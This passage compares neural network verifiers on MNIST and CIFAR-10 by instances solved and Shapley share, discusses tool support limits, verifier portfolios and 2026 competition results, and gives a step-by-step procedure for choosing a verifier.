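| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, solved | MNIST, Shapley share | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 0.32 | 841 | 0.34 |
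| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 0.31 | 76 | 0.03 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 0.16 | 400 | 0.12 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 0.14 | 915 | 0.42 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 0.06 | 307 | 0.09 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0.42 | 1,828 | 0.29 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 0.39 | 1,639 | 0.26 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 0.19 | 2,332 | 0.45 |

The Shapley value measures how much a verifier adds to a group. It is the number of instances the verifier solves that those added before it did not, averaged over every order in which the verifiers could be added one at a time. The table gives each verifier's value as a share of the total for tools on the same hardware.

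Suppose two verifiers solve ten instances each, eight of them in common. The verifier that joins first adds ten and the other adds two, so each has a Shapley value of six, the average over both orders. A simpler measure, the marginal contribution, counts only the instances that would go unsolved without a given verifier, which is two for each here. If both solved the same ten instances, each would have a marginal contribution of zero, although one of them is still needed to solve them. Each would have a Shapley value of five.

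Much of the reversal in verifier rankings between datasets comes from software support, which weakens the evidence that different networks need different verifiers. BaDNB went from last to first among the GPU tools, and nnenum fell from second place to last among the CPU tools. BaDNB failed on 1,312 MNIST instances, all because of unsupported structures or other technical errors rather than the time limit. Neurify failed on many MNIST instances because it accepts images only in certain array formats.

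The CIFAR-10 results also provide little evidence about how well the tools find proofs. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU tool solved, 2,262 had counterexamples and only 102 were proved, compared with 2,180 proved out of 2,308 on MNIST. BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore not necessarily due to better bounds.

The tools' ranking on a given set of networks also changed with the perturbation size, ε. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer instances than most other CPU tools when ε was small, but matched or beat them when it was large.

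Support was much worse beyond plain ReLU networks. Of the five CPU tools, only Marabou could process ReLU networks with max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small region. It solved 5 of 400 MNIST instances and none of 100 CIFAR-10 instances. Only VeriNet could verify tanh networks, and it solved 556 of 600 MNIST instances but none of 600 CIFAR-10 instances. Among the GPU tools, MN-BaB returned an error on every tanh instance.

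Older CPU tools can still be useful for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations. On MNIST, VeriNet solved 556 tanh instances and 581 sigmoid instances, while β-CROWN solved 319 and 306. These tests predate GenBaB, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Running several verifiers together

If verifiers solve different instances, a user can run several in parallel, as a portfolio, and stop when one finishes. A fair test must give the whole portfolio no more computing time than a single verifier gets.

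König and colleagues gave each of two CPU verifiers half an hour instead of giving one verifier an hour. On MNIST, nnenum and VeriNet together solved 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1 and 5 percent are much smaller than the differences between tools might suggest.

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a framework that builds portfolios from four verifiers. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR and a benchmark of small synthetic networks with two inputs, the portfolios reduced total time by a factor of at most 1.5 compared with a single verifier. They had less effect on the number of instances solved, with timeouts falling by a factor of at most 1.12, or about 11%.

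Automatic tuning of the tools' settings brought no meaningful improvement in Spek's experiments. Long running times allowed few trials, the instances varied too much for one setting to suit them all, and the tools often failed with errors. Tuning can help in narrower cases, as earlier work that tuned portfolios of mixed-integer verifiers reduced CPU time by factors of 1.6 to 10.3.

Portfolios had even less room to solve more instances in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 instances, so adding other tools could raise its total by at most 6.6 percent. Of those 209, 77 are transformer instances, where ACT alone may provide most of the possible gain. This limit applies to α,β-CROWN as tuned by its developers, and a user with default settings may benefit more from a second tool.

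### Choosing a verifier for a new network

These results support the following order of steps.

1. Run an attack. It needs no abstract domain, and SuperSimple's attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the full α,β-CROWN.

2. Try linear bounds without splitting. They proved 120 of the malware properties, only one fewer than α,β-CROWN. For a network with certified patch training, try the box first, given its results against DeepZ.

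3. Test whether each candidate verifier accepts the network. König and colleagues found that missing support caused more failures than the time limit for several tools, even though all of them should have accepted the common file format. Run one very small perturbation through the complete network, because a list of supported activation functions will not reveal problems with array formats or layer structure.

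4. If a graphics processor is available, start with α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 regular track, it proved at least as many properties as every other tool on all benchmarks except the two with doubtful results. Without a graphics processor, nnenum is a reasonable choice for a small ReLU network with few inputs. It proved all 139 of the ACAS Xu properties that any tool proved, using only CPUs. For a small sigmoid or tanh network, VeriNet has the best CPU results.

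5. Compare two or three tools on a sample of the actual properties, at the perturbation size that matters. Marabou's rank changed with ε, and the order of PyRAT and NeuralSAT appears to have reversed between two transformers. Count proofs and counterexamples separately, and record errors separately from timeouts. Include a tool with a different domain, such as PyRAT, but judge it by its results on the sample.

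6. Form a portfolio only if the tools solve different instances in that sample or differ greatly in speed. Divide the time budget between them when estimating the gain, as König and colleagues did. Leave extensive tuning until last, given how little it achieved in Spek's tests.

7. Check the answers. Run every counterexample through the original network, and repeat important proofs with a second verifier that uses different code. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result in 2026, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It solved 59 of the 60 instances there, but that one result reduced its score to 83, behind Vibecheck's 100.
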